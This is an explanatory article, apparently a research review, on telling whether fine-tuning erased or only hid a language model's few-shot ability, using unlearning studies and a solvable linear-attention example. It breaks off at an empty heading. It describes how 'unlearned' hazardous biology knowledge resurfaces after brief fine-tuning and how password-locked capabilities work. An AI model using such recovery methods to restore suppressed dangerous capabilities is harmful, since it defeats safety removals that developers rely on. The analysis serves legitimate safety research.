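# How to tell whether fine-tuning erased a language model's few-shot ability or only hid it

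## What is a few-shot ability, and how can fine-tuning take it away?

Few-shot ability is a language model's ability to do a new task better when its prompt includes a few worked examples of that task. Many models acquire it during their long initial training on general text. Fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on narrower data, sometimes weakens the ability or makes it disappear from the model's answers. It is harder to determine whether the model has lost the ability or still has it but no longer shows it than to notice the decline.

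A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. After training, the weights stay fixed, whatever prompt the model is given.

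The usual vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, or demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several (for GPT-3 typically 10 to 100, in later experiments often five or seven). One of the GPT-3 prompts, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, asks for a translation. With one of its three demonstrations left out it runs:

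```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The right continuation is "fromage". Without the two middle lines, the prompt would be zero-shot. Researchers also call using such demonstrations in-context learning. Unlike fine-tuning, it does not update the model's weights, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

People fine-tune models partly so that the models can answer questions without demonstrations in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) points out that long prompts require more computation every time someone uses the model. But this kind of fine-tuning trains the model on questions without demonstrations, so it doesn't reward the model for using demonstrations.

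### Measuring the ability

The natural measure of few-shot ability is the gain, which is accuracy with n demonstrations minus accuracy with none. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations and 85.0 with several, a gain of 3.5 points. This is weak evidence of few-shot ability, because the model could already do most of the task without demonstrations. The cheese prompt has the same weakness. A model trained on French text can produce "fromage" unaided, and the demonstrations may only show it that the answer should be just a French word.

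A cleaner measurement uses tasks whose answers cannot already be in the model's weights. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes how to make one by renaming the labels of an ordinary task, such as replacing "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar" when sorting reviews. Without demonstrations, nothing indicates which label means what, so any systematic success must come from the prompt. A harder version swaps the ordinary labels, so that praise counts as "negative", and the model must follow the demonstrations even though they contradict what its training text suggests. With small models trained on numbers, researchers can draw a new random function for each prompt and use pairs of its inputs and outputs as the demonstrations.

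These measures can disagree. In the same work, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions) made models better with invented labels and worse with flipped ones, so whether it seemed to damage few-shot ability depended on the test. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) later reported that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels raised accuracy on flipped labels from well below random guessing to about that level or slightly above, even though this training contained no flipped labels. The paper describes this as restoring the ability to follow flipped labels, but a model that followed them perfectly could reach 100%. The models had mostly stopped answering according to the labels' ordinary meanings, but they did not reliably use the flipped ones.

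Plain accuracy misleads more often than either of these tests, because zero-shot accuracy can rise while accuracy with demonstrations falls. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on three sequences of tasks and then tested them on four general benchmarks. Average accuracy with five demonstrations fell in all twelve runs, by 4.73 to 19.60 points. In one of those runs, Llama2-13B-chat's zero-shot accuracy rose by 4.66 points while its accuracy with demonstrations fell by 4.73.

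The gain from demonstrations can also mislead, because some models do worse with demonstrations even as released. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that Llama-2 7B Chat scores 93.6 without demonstrations and at most 88.7 in any condition with them, while Qwen2.5 32B Instruct goes from 79.1 to as high as 99.2. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) found that BLOOMZ and mT0, which had been fine-tuned on large collections of zero-shot tasks, did worse with demonstrations in every case, and attributed this to that training. The explanation may well be right, but a negative gain in a released model can't establish that fine-tuning caused a loss. Establishing that requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, using its accuracy with demonstrations, its accuracy without them, and the difference between the two.

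### Two observed losses

Lee and colleagues made such a comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 questions from the Humanities part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The training text included the answer to each question and reasoning written by another model, GPT-4.1-mini. They trained for five passes over the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Here, the corrections applied to the attention layers, which let a model use earlier parts of its prompt. The researchers tried several learning rates, kept the one with the best zero-shot accuracy on Humanities, and then tested the model in four subject areas with no demonstrations and with seven. The gains in the table are differences between their accuracies.

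| Subject area | Zero-shot accuracy (%), before → after | 7-shot accuracy (%), before → after | Gain from demonstrations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 63.62 → 69.30 | 70.13 → 66.06 | +6.51 → −3.24 |
| Social Sciences | 70.12 → 75.15 | 75.33 → 73.26 | +5.21 → −1.89 |
| STEM | 70.69 → 68.27 | 71.77 → 66.72 | +1.08 → −1.55 |
| Other | 63.52 → 63.65 | 64.06 → 62.91 | +0.54 → −0.74 |

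Demonstrations raised accuracy in all four areas before fine-tuning and lowered it in all four afterwards. On Humanities, the gain from demonstrations fell by 9.75 points, but more than half of that fall comes from the better zero-shot score. The rest, a drop of about four points in 7-shot accuracy, looks like damage.

Lee and colleagues report standard errors of 0.2 points or less for these figures, but those reflect only the variation across three runs on the same questions. The whole test had 1,000 questions. If the four areas had equal shares, each accuracy would be based on about 250 questions, and the choice of questions alone would give it a standard error of nearly three points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but the 1.15-point drop in "Other" is still too small to rely on by itself. The agreement across all four areas is better evidence than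 the result for any one area.

The damage also depended on which weights the training changed. In one variant, the researchers restricted the corrections to the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes along once the model has selected where to look. With this restriction, 7-shot accuracy fell by 2.38 points on Humanities and by only 0.42 on STEM, a pattern they had predicted from theorems about a much simplified model. Another variant, which mixed prompts with demonstrations into the training, shows that the gain alone can be very misleading. Its gain on STEM was 13.04 points, against 1.08 for the original model, but this was because zero-shot accuracy had fallen by 18.45 points while 7-shot accuracy had fallen by 6.48.

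A model may already know the answers to many exam questions, so its score on them doesn't cleanly measure learning from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues therefore built another task from the same questions, in which the model chose which of four ranges contained the question's word count. The original model scored 26.67% zero-shot, close to guessing, which suggests that it hadn't already learned the task. After full fine-tuning, the model scored 46.57% 7-shot. But they don't report a 7-shot score for the original model, so we can't tell from this task how much few-shot ability fine-tuning took away.

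Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) report an older and more dramatic result in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*. They trained Llama2-7B-Chat on six tasks one after another, with 5,000 examples each: judging the stance of Chinese texts, classifying statements on monetary policy, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems. By the end, the model's accuracy on general tests of common sense, science and social studies had fallen by 10.24 points on average when the questions were in instruction form, but had risen by 1.93 when the same material was posed as plain sentences to complete. The model had apparently kept the facts but become worse at following instructions. Adding demonstrations, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy by 14.67 points.

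The main results table of the same paper shows an even wider gap. Before the training, demonstrations raised the average score from 52.76 to 54.31. Afterwards, the model scored 48.69 without demonstrations and 26.73 with them, which is close to chance on a four-option question. The size of the loss depends on the evaluation, and even more on the training. Accuracy with demonstrations fell by 27.58 points after the original six tasks, but by 4.56 after a sequence of fifteen classification and question-answering tasks, with a single pass over each, and by 2.53 after six short tasks with simple instructions.

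### Hidden or erased

In losses like these, fine-tuning may have either hidden the ability or erased it. If the ability is hidden, the weights still contain what produces it, but ordinary use no longer brings it out. If it is erased, the model retains nothing of the ability that would give it an advantage over a model that never had it.

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes fine-tuning a model called mT5 XXL to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with only two possible answers. As the model's accuracy on this task rose, its score on one-shot question answering dropped sharply, and it started giving "True/False" style outputs to trivia questions. Two different causes could produce the same wrong answers. Perhaps the model could still use the demonstration, but its new answering habit overrode it. Or perhaps the training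 had destroyed its ability to use demonstrations, and it fell back on the habit.

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuning had hidden their model's few-shot ability rather than erased it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.03 without demonstrations and 0.15 with ten. They averaged the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes before answering) over ten-shot prompts for this task, then added the resulting vector to its activations as it answered questions. Accuracy rose to 0.47. A vector taken from the original model raised it only slightly higher, to 0.49, so the fine-tuned model must still have held most of what this task required. This is good evidence about CommonsenseQA, but it does not establish that the model could again benefit from demonstrations of a new task, which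 is what few-shot ability means.

Whether fine-tuning erased an ability or only hid it determines what it would take to restore it. A different prompt or a little training may bring back a hidden ability, but the model has to relearn an erased one. A hidden ability can also resurface under an unusual prompt or after more training, so the distinction matters for predicting a model's later behaviour and for deciding how far to trust a developer's claim that the model cannot do something.

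A low accuracy score doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased an ability or only hid it, because either would lower the score. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed both cases at the same low score, though they studied grammar rules rather than few-shot ability. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models' use of the dropped rules soon fell from about half to nearly zero. For a long time, the models could still interpret those rules when they appeared in the prompt and predict what came next. They lost this competence only after orders of magnitude more training. The rate at which they produced the dropped rules was close to zero both before and after that loss.

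It also matters when in training the test is run, because scores sometimes recover. In *New News* (2025), fine-tuning on invented news items improved models' answers about the news, but sometimes made them worse at answering when the news was in the prompt. That accuracy often recovered with enough training, though the experiment tested the use of facts in a prompt, not demonstrations. In a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, Llama2-7B-chat's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its original value after the second task in a sequence, but was at 122% two tasks later.

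## What would have to be gone for the ability to count as erased?

Anyone testing whether a model's few-shot ability is erased must first decide where to look for traces of it. An ability can be absent from a model's answers but present in its internal activations, or seem absent from both and still come back after a little training. Researchers have defined erasure in different ways, mostly in work on unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a model while keeping the rest. Their examples concern facts, languages or arithmetic, so applying their definitions to learning from demonstrations requires some care.

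### What a readout can find inside the model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, define a capability by what a model computes on the way to its answer. They divide each input x into a part that identifies what the model should do and a part, x_d, that holds the data it should do it to. A capability C is a function f_C that gives the correct output for each piece of data. A model M has the capability if, for every input in a stated domain, there is some layer l at which

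Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Here Read_l is a linear readout, so it only takes weighted sums of the activations at layer l. Jain and colleagues call this an idealisation and don't expect every capability of a real model to meet it perfectly.

Their example of why the domain matters is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds numbers from 0 to 255. The number 300 needs nine binary digits, so a circuit that keeps only the lowest eight treats it as 44 and returns 49 for 300 + 5. This error outside the circuit's range doesn't show that it can't add 30 and 5. Similarly, a claim that fine-tuning erased a few-shot ability is incomplete unless it specifies the kinds of task and the number of demonstrations it covers.

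The adder can also illustrate a hidden ability if someone adds a final stage that flips every digit of the result. The sum of 3 and 5 is 8, or 00001000, and the altered circuit returns 11110111, which is 247. Every answer is now wrong, but the layer before the flip still holds the right sum, so on this definition the circuit can still add. Jain and colleagues call such an added stage a wrapper, and they argue that fine-tuning typically produces one. In one of their experiments, a model built to count one letter is fine-tuned to count another, on strings where the count of the second letter always exceeds the count of the first by the same amount. The model can get every training answer right by counting the first letter as before and adding that amount.

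But a circuit can also meet the definition without having the ability. If we remove the adding stages and leave only the wires that carry the digits of the two inputs, a readout that weights those digits by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 still returns the correct sum, because the sum is a linear function of the digits. The circuit then counts as able to add, even though the readout is doing the adding. This doesn't work if the readout has to produce the sum in binary, since even the last digit of the sum is not a linear function of the input digits.

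The same problem is worse for few-shot ability. If researchers use labelled examples to fit a new readout for each new task, the readout learns the task from those examples, when the model should be learning it from its demonstrations. To avoid this, they would have to treat the demonstrations as part of the data x_d, use one fixed readout, and check that it gives the right answers on tasks that were not used to fit it.

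### What prompts or further training can bring back

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if nothing of that kind can. A password here is a string that the model has been trained to require in the prompt before it answers well. This criterion doesn't involve the internal readout that Dingeto tests, so the paper's findings about the readout are not true by definition. Dingeto also says that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge that is erased in this sense.

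Some methods of elicitation don't fit on either side of this line. In the CommonsenseQA experiment described earlier, Jiang and colleagues changed no weights, but they added a vector to the model's activations, which is not a prompt, a password or a trigger. The criterion also needs a level of success that counts as recovery, because a model that picked its words at random would occasionally answer correctly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a limited amount of computation. Below one threshold, success is practically impossible, and above a higher one it is reliable. A prompt that raises a model from below the lower threshold to somewhere between the two has recovered only part of the ability.

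Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, set a much stricter standard, under which information is gone only if nobody can recover it by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. Taken literally, this would rule out every model, since fine-tuning on a biology textbook teaches biology even to a model that never knew any. "Recover" therefore has to exclude learning the material from the new data. Doshi and Stickland's own experiment fits this reading, because they fine-tuned unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages, and not on the biology the models were supposed to have forgotten. If the biology comes back after that, the new training is unlikely to have supplied it. Their definition doesn't settle harder cases, such as fine-tuning on a textbook that covers a third of the questions. Settling those would require knowing how much a model that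 had never learned the material gains from the same textbook.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

That comparison is at the centre of a definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend against what they regard as loose use of the term "machine unlearning". Let D be the training data, F the part whose influence someone wants removed, and R everything else. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Yoon and his co-authors therefore compare probability distributions over models. If Θ′ is the model after unlearning and Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R alone, unlearning is exact when the two have the same distribution, and approximate when

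Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here 𝓛 is the distribution, Dist is a measure of distance between two distributions, and τ is the tolerated difference. Dist can compare either the models' weights or their behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, as long as the baseline is the retrained model.

Low accuracy on F doesn't by itself show that a model behaves like one retrained without F. The retrained model may still guess an answer or work it out from other texts, so its accuracy is seldom zero. A model that refuses every question about F scores zero but doesn't match the retrained model, which wouldn't refuse them all.

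Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use a narrower version for single facts, such as where a person was born. They require the model's probabilities for the possible answers to have the same entropy as those of a model trained without that fact. Entropy is higher the more evenly the probability is spread. They argue that a method that only adds false birthplaces fails, because it moves the probability to a few wrong towns and leaves the entropy too low. But this requirement is weak, because a model that gives the right town a probability of 70% and three others 10% each has the same entropy as one that gives a wrong town 70% and three others 10% each.

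Comparing behaviour more fully doesn't remove the difficulty, as Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, using a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of each, and a second model of the same design on the English text alone. The second model is a never-trained control, which is as similar as possible to the model under test but never acquired the ability. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model then had no more ability in Korean than the control.

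When the researchers then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the control, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even though one retains traces of an ability the other never had. Yoon and his co-authors partly allow for this by recommending a test of whether further training brings the forgotten material back more readily than it would in a retrained model.

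### Success, if the model tried

Philosophers have long distinguished having an ability from displaying it. On the conditional analysis, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose that ability in a badly lit room. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Output directed at the task stands in for "trying" and needn't imply that the model intends anything.

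They also propose a test for whether a model is attempting a task. If a model is adding when it answers 57 to 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gives the right sum, but its answer stays 57 when the numbers change. It isn't attempting addition, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

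This account fits the suppression hypothesis, the claim that a seemingly lost ability is only hidden. If the fine-tuned mT5 model that gave "True/False" answers to trivia questions was no longer trying to answer them, its failures aren't evidence that it can't. Harding and Sharadin similarly think training that discourages hate speech mostly leaves the ability to produce it intact and makes the model less likely to try.

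It is hard to decide when a model has been suitably tested. Any model succeeds with a prompt that contains the answer, but Harding and Sharadin can exclude that case because copying explains the output better than ability does. They also raise the opposite case, which is harder for their account, where training is so thorough that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although it would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. As a possible fix, they suggest requiring that some suitable action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model gives it a reasonable probability. This would bring their account close to Dingeto's criterion, because what a model is likely to do depends on what prompts can bring out.

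Harding and Sharadin treat demonstrations partly as a way of getting a model to try a task, but demonstrations can't play that role neutrally in a test of few-shot ability, because using them is the ability being tested. A version of the addition test can help show whether the model is trying. Suppose the demonstrations label good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar", and a researcher swaps the two labels. If the model's answers never change, it isn't trying to use the demonstrations, and its failure leaves open whether it could. If its answers do follow the labels but are wrong far more often than before fine-tuning, the model is trying the task but doing it badly, which is better evidence of a real loss.

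### Opposite verdicts on the same method

Whether an ability counts as erased can depend heavily on the definition, as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) shows. RMU trains a model so that its activations at one layer move towards a fixed random direction on texts about the topic to be forgotten, but stay close to their original values on other texts. Doshi and Stickland tested an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

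| Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology | Accuracy | Accuracy on the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| After RMU | 0.146 | 0.391 |
| After RMU, with the most effective alternative prompt (translation into Hindi) | 0.293 | 0.321 |
| After RMU and fine-tuning on general web text | 0.657 | not given |

Translating the questions into Hindi doubled the RMU model's accuracy, mainly because the model answered more of them. Judging from the two columns, it answered only about 37% of the questions in English and about 91% in Hindi. A smaller share of its answers was correct in Hindi, so translation didn't recover much biology knowledge. Fine-tuning on web pages recovered nearly all of it. Doshi and Stickland trained for 1,000 steps but report that 100 were enough in most cases.

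Dingeto classes RMU as erasure because prompts don't bring the knowledge back. Doshi and Stickland conclude that methods like RMU teach a model to filter out harmful questions without removing the information. Lee, Foote and colleagues, who tested RMU and two other methods, describe existing unlearning methods as suppressing capabilities. Yoon and colleagues list the paper that introduced RMU under "obfuscation", their heading for methods that distort a model's internal activations.

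There is little dispute about what happens in the experiments. Dingeto accepts that fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, and the disagreement is mostly over whether that should count against erasure. Even by Dingeto's own criterion, the result for Zephyr isn't completely clear. The RMU model was right on 39% of the questions it answered in English, which is well above guessing, though those may have been the easier questions.

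The other two definitions don't give a clear answer. Dingeto's readout of the model's internal states fell to about the level for unknown facts in some RMU models. On Jain and colleagues' definition, this suggests erasure, although another readout might do better. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the low accuracy on answered questions suggests that the model tries and fails, so it lacks the ability. But they also accept success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that a model already had an ability, and by that standard the RMU model probably still had it.

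### Undoing the training or losing the ability

Part of the confusion comes from mistaking a claim about a model's history for a claim about its present disposition. "The influence of this training data is gone" is about history, while "these weights no longer give the model any advantage at this task" is about disposition, and either can be true without the other. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without certain documents may still answer questions about them because its other training data contains the same information. The documents' influence is then gone, but the model still has the knowledge. They also imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to remove its influence. If the model refuses to reproduce those solutions but keeps the skill it gained from them, the influence remains.

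Someone who asks a company to delete their data wants to know whether a model trained on it still shows its influence. This historical question is hard to state for few-shot ability, because nobody can point to a particular set of documents that taught it, so there is no F to leave out when retraining. Identifying such a set wouldn't help much, since fine-tuning might destroy few-shot ability but leave thousands of other effects of the same documents in place. The model would then fail a historical test even though the ability was gone. Users and developers mostly want to know what the model can do with demonstrations now and how easily a lost ability could return, both of which depend on its current weights.

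Disposition should include how the weights respond to further training. If it covered only responses to prompts, the RMU model would count as having permanently lost its biology knowledge, even though a hundred steps of further training restored most of it. Harding and Sharadin would object that fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success is not strictly the earlier model's success, which is why they call such evidence indirect. A never-trained control strengthens the evidence considerably. If the same fine-tuning restores the ability in one model but doesn't produce it in the control, the training data can't be the whole explanation, and the first model's weights must contain something the control lacks.

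### A working definition

These considerations lead to a definition that depends on comparison. A model's few-shot ability is erased, relative to a stated set of tests and a stated budget, if the model has no advantage over a never-trained control on any of those tests within that budget. In symbols, let S_t(M, b) be the score that model M reaches on test t after at most b units of data, training or computation have gone into elicitation (any attempt to bring the ability out). With C as the control, B as the full budget and τ as a margin for measurement noise, the ability is erased if

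S_t(M, b) − S_t(C, b) ≤ τ for every test t and every b up to B

A test specifies the kind of task, the number of demonstrations and how to elicit the ability, whether by rewording prompts, altering activations or training the model further. It should measure accuracy with demonstrations on tasks the model can't do without them, such as sorting reviews under invented labels.

This definition is strict. A model that has lost most of the ability but kept some component of it may relearn faster than the control, in which case the ability is neither fully erased nor hidden intact. The result also depends heavily on the control. Lee, Foote and colleagues could make a control by leaving out the Korean text, but few-shot ability has no obvious text to leave out, and almost any model would have an advantage over a control that is worse at language in general. For large models, researchers will usually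 have to accept an imperfect control and state how it differs from the model they are testing.

Suppose a fine-tuned model and its control each see seven demonstrations of a sorting task with two invented labels, and both score 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then train each model on 200 prompts with demonstrations of other tasks. If the fine-tuned model now scores 80% on the sorting task and the control 52%, the fine-tuned model had kept at least part of its few-shot ability. If both score 52%, the ability counts as erased for that test and a budget of 200 prompts. Training both models on 20,000 prompts might still reveal an advantage for the fine-tuned model, which would not contradict the earlier result.

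## How do a hidden and an erased ability differ in a model small enough to solve by hand?

In a sufficiently small model, algebra can show whether fine-tuning left the few-shot ability in place, which nobody can tell from the weights of a large model. Lee and colleagues analysed such a small model to predict what fine-tuning does to few-shot ability. In their equations, one model has lost the part that learns from demonstrations, and another still has this part but doesn't use the answers in the prompt. Both fail on new tasks, and because we know which one lost the ability, we can use them to test the criteria from the previous section.

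### The model and its task

The task is linear regression. Each input x is a list of five independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A task is a list θ of five weights whose squares add up to 1, and the correct answer is

y = θ·x + noise

where θ·x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The noise has variance 0.1. A prompt contains n demonstrations of one task, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a question x without its answer. A model that doesn't know θ has to work it out from the demonstrations.

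Errors here are average squared errors. No model can get below 0.1 on a new question, because the noise is unpredictable. Always answering 0, which requires no information about the task, gives an error of 1.1.

The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models. It has two matrices: the query-key matrix Q, which determines how much weight each demonstration gets for a given question, and the value matrix V, which determines what each demonstration contributes. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* describes the corresponding parts of ordinary attention as independent operations on the input.

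Let θ₀ be the task used for fine-tuning. For every model discussed below, four numbers describe the two matrices, and the output is

ŷ = 1/(n+1) × [ Σ (s θ₀·xᵢ + w yᵢ)(q + r xᵢ·x) + (s θ₀·x)(q + r x·x) ]

The sum runs over the demonstrations, and the last term comes from the question, which the layer treats as one more demonstration with a blank answer. In V, s sets how strongly the fine-tuning task is stored, and w sets how strongly the answers in the prompt are used. In Q, q gives every demonstration the same constant weight, and r sets the size of the part that compares a demonstration's input with the question's. This part, which can be called the regression block, is a five-by-five matrix, here r times the identity.

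Pretraining on many tasks with long prompts leads to s = 0, q = 0, r = 1 and w close to 1. The output is then roughly the average of yᵢ(xᵢ·x), so a demonstration pushes the prediction towards its own answer if its input resembles the question, and away from it if its input points the opposite way. Over many demonstrations this average approaches θ·x, which is the correct answer apart from noise. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that such a layer in effect performs one training step on the demonstrations, starting from a guess of zero for every weight in θ. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) contains the theorem that locates this solution, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training reaches the best solution from a suitable starting point.

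Even this intact model needs at least five demonstrations to do better than it does with none. Its error is 1.1 with no demonstrations, rises to 1.98 with one, and falls to 0.40 with twenty. A test with three demonstrations would wrongly suggest that the model had no few-shot ability.

### Two ways to lose the ability

Fine-tuning trains the model on θ₀ without demonstrations. Only the last term of the output then remains:

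ŷ = (s θ₀·x)(q + r x·x)

The right answer is θ₀·x, so the best solution has sq = 1 and r = 0. If r isn't zero, the output contains an unwanted factor that grows with the size of the input. Training all the weights removes the regression block because the block interferes with zero-shot answers.

Lee and colleagues' solution for this case has r = 0, w = 1, any positive s, and q = 1/s. Putting these into the formula gives

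ŷ = 1/(n+1) × [ θ₀·(x₁ + … + xₙ + x) + (1/s)(y₁ + … + yₙ) ]

No term in this model multiplies a demonstration by the question. As n grows, the inputs and answers average to zero, so the prediction approaches 0 and the error approaches 1.1, even on the fine-tuning task. This is the erased model, though the name will need qualification. Any positive s gives the same zero-shot answers, and s = 1/9 makes the comparison with the second model easiest.

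The second model comes from freezing Q at its pretrained value and fine-tuning only V. The regression block stays at r = 1, and the lowest zero-shot error the model can reach is 0.322 instead of 0.1, at s = 1/9. Because the question's answer is blank, w has no effect on this error, so Lee and colleagues choose the w closest to its pretrained value, which is 0.77 after pretraining with twenty demonstrations per prompt.

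Setting w to 0 goes beyond their paper, whose theorem covers only positive w, but it fits the fine-tuning data equally well. It could also happen in practice. Many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and in this model nothing in the fine-tuning data would pull w back. The result is the hidden model:

ŷ = 1/(n+1) × [ Σ (θ₀·xᵢ/9)(xᵢ·x) + (θ₀·x/9)(x·x) ]

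It still compares every demonstration with the question, but the answers yᵢ have dropped out.

To test for few-shot ability, take a task orthogonal to θ₀, meaning that θ·θ₀ = 0, so that knowing θ₀ is no help. If θ₀ is "the answer is the first number of the input", the new task could be "the answer is the second number". With very many demonstrations, the error on such a task is

E = 0.1 + (1 − rw)² + (rs)²

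The middle term disappears only if the model both compares inputs (r) and uses answers (w). The last term is the error caused by interference from the stored task.

| Model | s | w | q | r | Zero-shot error on θ₀ | Error on the new task, very many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| Erased | 1/9 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.100 |
| Hidden | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.322 | 1.112 |

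On the new task, the hidden model scores slightly worse than the erased one. Changing the hidden model's w from 0 to 1 lowers its error from 1.112 to 0.112.

### Looking for a prompt that works

Reversing the signs of the labels, rescaling them or replacing them with arbitrary numbers can't help the hidden model, because its output doesn't depend on the labels.

The erased model, however, can give the right answer to any question if the prompt is chosen to produce it. If the right answer is a, a single demonstration with input x₁ = −x and answer y₁ = 2a/9 makes the two inputs cancel, and the output is ½ × 9 × 2a/9 = a. This prompt works only because its writer already knew a, and finding a for a new task means doing the regression. A tester who accepted any successful prompt would therefore wrongly conclude that the erased model has the ability. A tester who tried only new labels would make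 the opposite mistake and conclude that the hidden model lacks it.

There is a prompt that brings out the hidden ability without doing the model's work. In every demonstration, replace the first number of the input with nine times the demonstration's answer. In the question, replace the first number with 0. If θ₀ is "the answer is the first number", then θ₀·xᵢ/9 is now equal to yᵢ, and the output becomes

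ŷ = 1/(n+1) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

where xᵢ·x now involves only the other four numbers. This is the pretrained model's regression. The new task doesn't use the first number, so nothing relevant is lost, and the error falls to 0.1 with very many demonstrations. With twenty, it falls from 1.12 to 0.35. The rewriting copies answers to a place where the fine-tuned V still has a nonzero weight, and the model does the rest.

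The same rewriting does not help the erased model, and neither does any other rule that rewrites the demonstrations and the question independently of each other. With r = 0, the output is the sum of a term that depends only on the demonstrations and a term that depends only on the question. The correct answer, θ·x, multiplies information from the two, and averaged over all tasks, no such sum predicts it better than always answering 0.

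A fair prompt test therefore has to restrict what the prompt writer may compute, rather than just try more prompts. Otherwise, a prompt can supply the answer and make an erased ability look hidden. But if the restriction is too narrow, such as allowing only new labels, the test misses a hidden ability. The prompt that worked here wasn't obvious, since writing it required knowing where fine-tuning had stored θ₀ and how strongly.

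### Looking inside the model

The hidden model seems an easy case for an internal test, because its comparison of inputs is intact. Suppose the layer first weights each demonstration using Q, adds the weighted demonstrations together and only then applies V. Just before V, one entry of the hidden model's internal state is

1/(n+1) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

This entry is the answer to the new task, and a readout that copies it would recover that answer. V then multiplies the entry by w = 0. At the same point, the erased model has only nine times the average of the inputs and nine times the average of the answers. It has not multiplied any demonstration's answer by that demonstration's input, so no fixed linear readout can recover θ·x.

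But the output is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them in a different order changes the intermediate results but not the output. Standard attention code applies V to each demonstration first and then weights the results. In the model with the hidden ability, that first step removes the answers, so no later internal state contains the product of an answer and an input. Whether a probe finds the ability would therefore depend on the order in which the code multiplies the matrices, even though the function is the same.

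A third order multiplies each xᵢ by its yᵢ before using either matrix. This produces the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which is all the regression needs from the demonstrations. The sum depends only on the prompt, so it appears in the hidden model, the erased model and a model with random weights alike, and we can't learn anything about these models by finding it. Even if a model skipped this step, a sufficiently powerful probe could do the regression from the raw prompt, just as a readout could do the adding for the circuit without its adding stages.

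A positive result is therefore informative only if the same probe fails on a control model that was never trained, and a negative result applies only to the states the researchers examined. Jain and colleagues' definition of having an ability requires a correct linear readout at some layer. By that definition, the hidden model has the ability only if the state before V counts as a layer.

### Relearning from demonstrations

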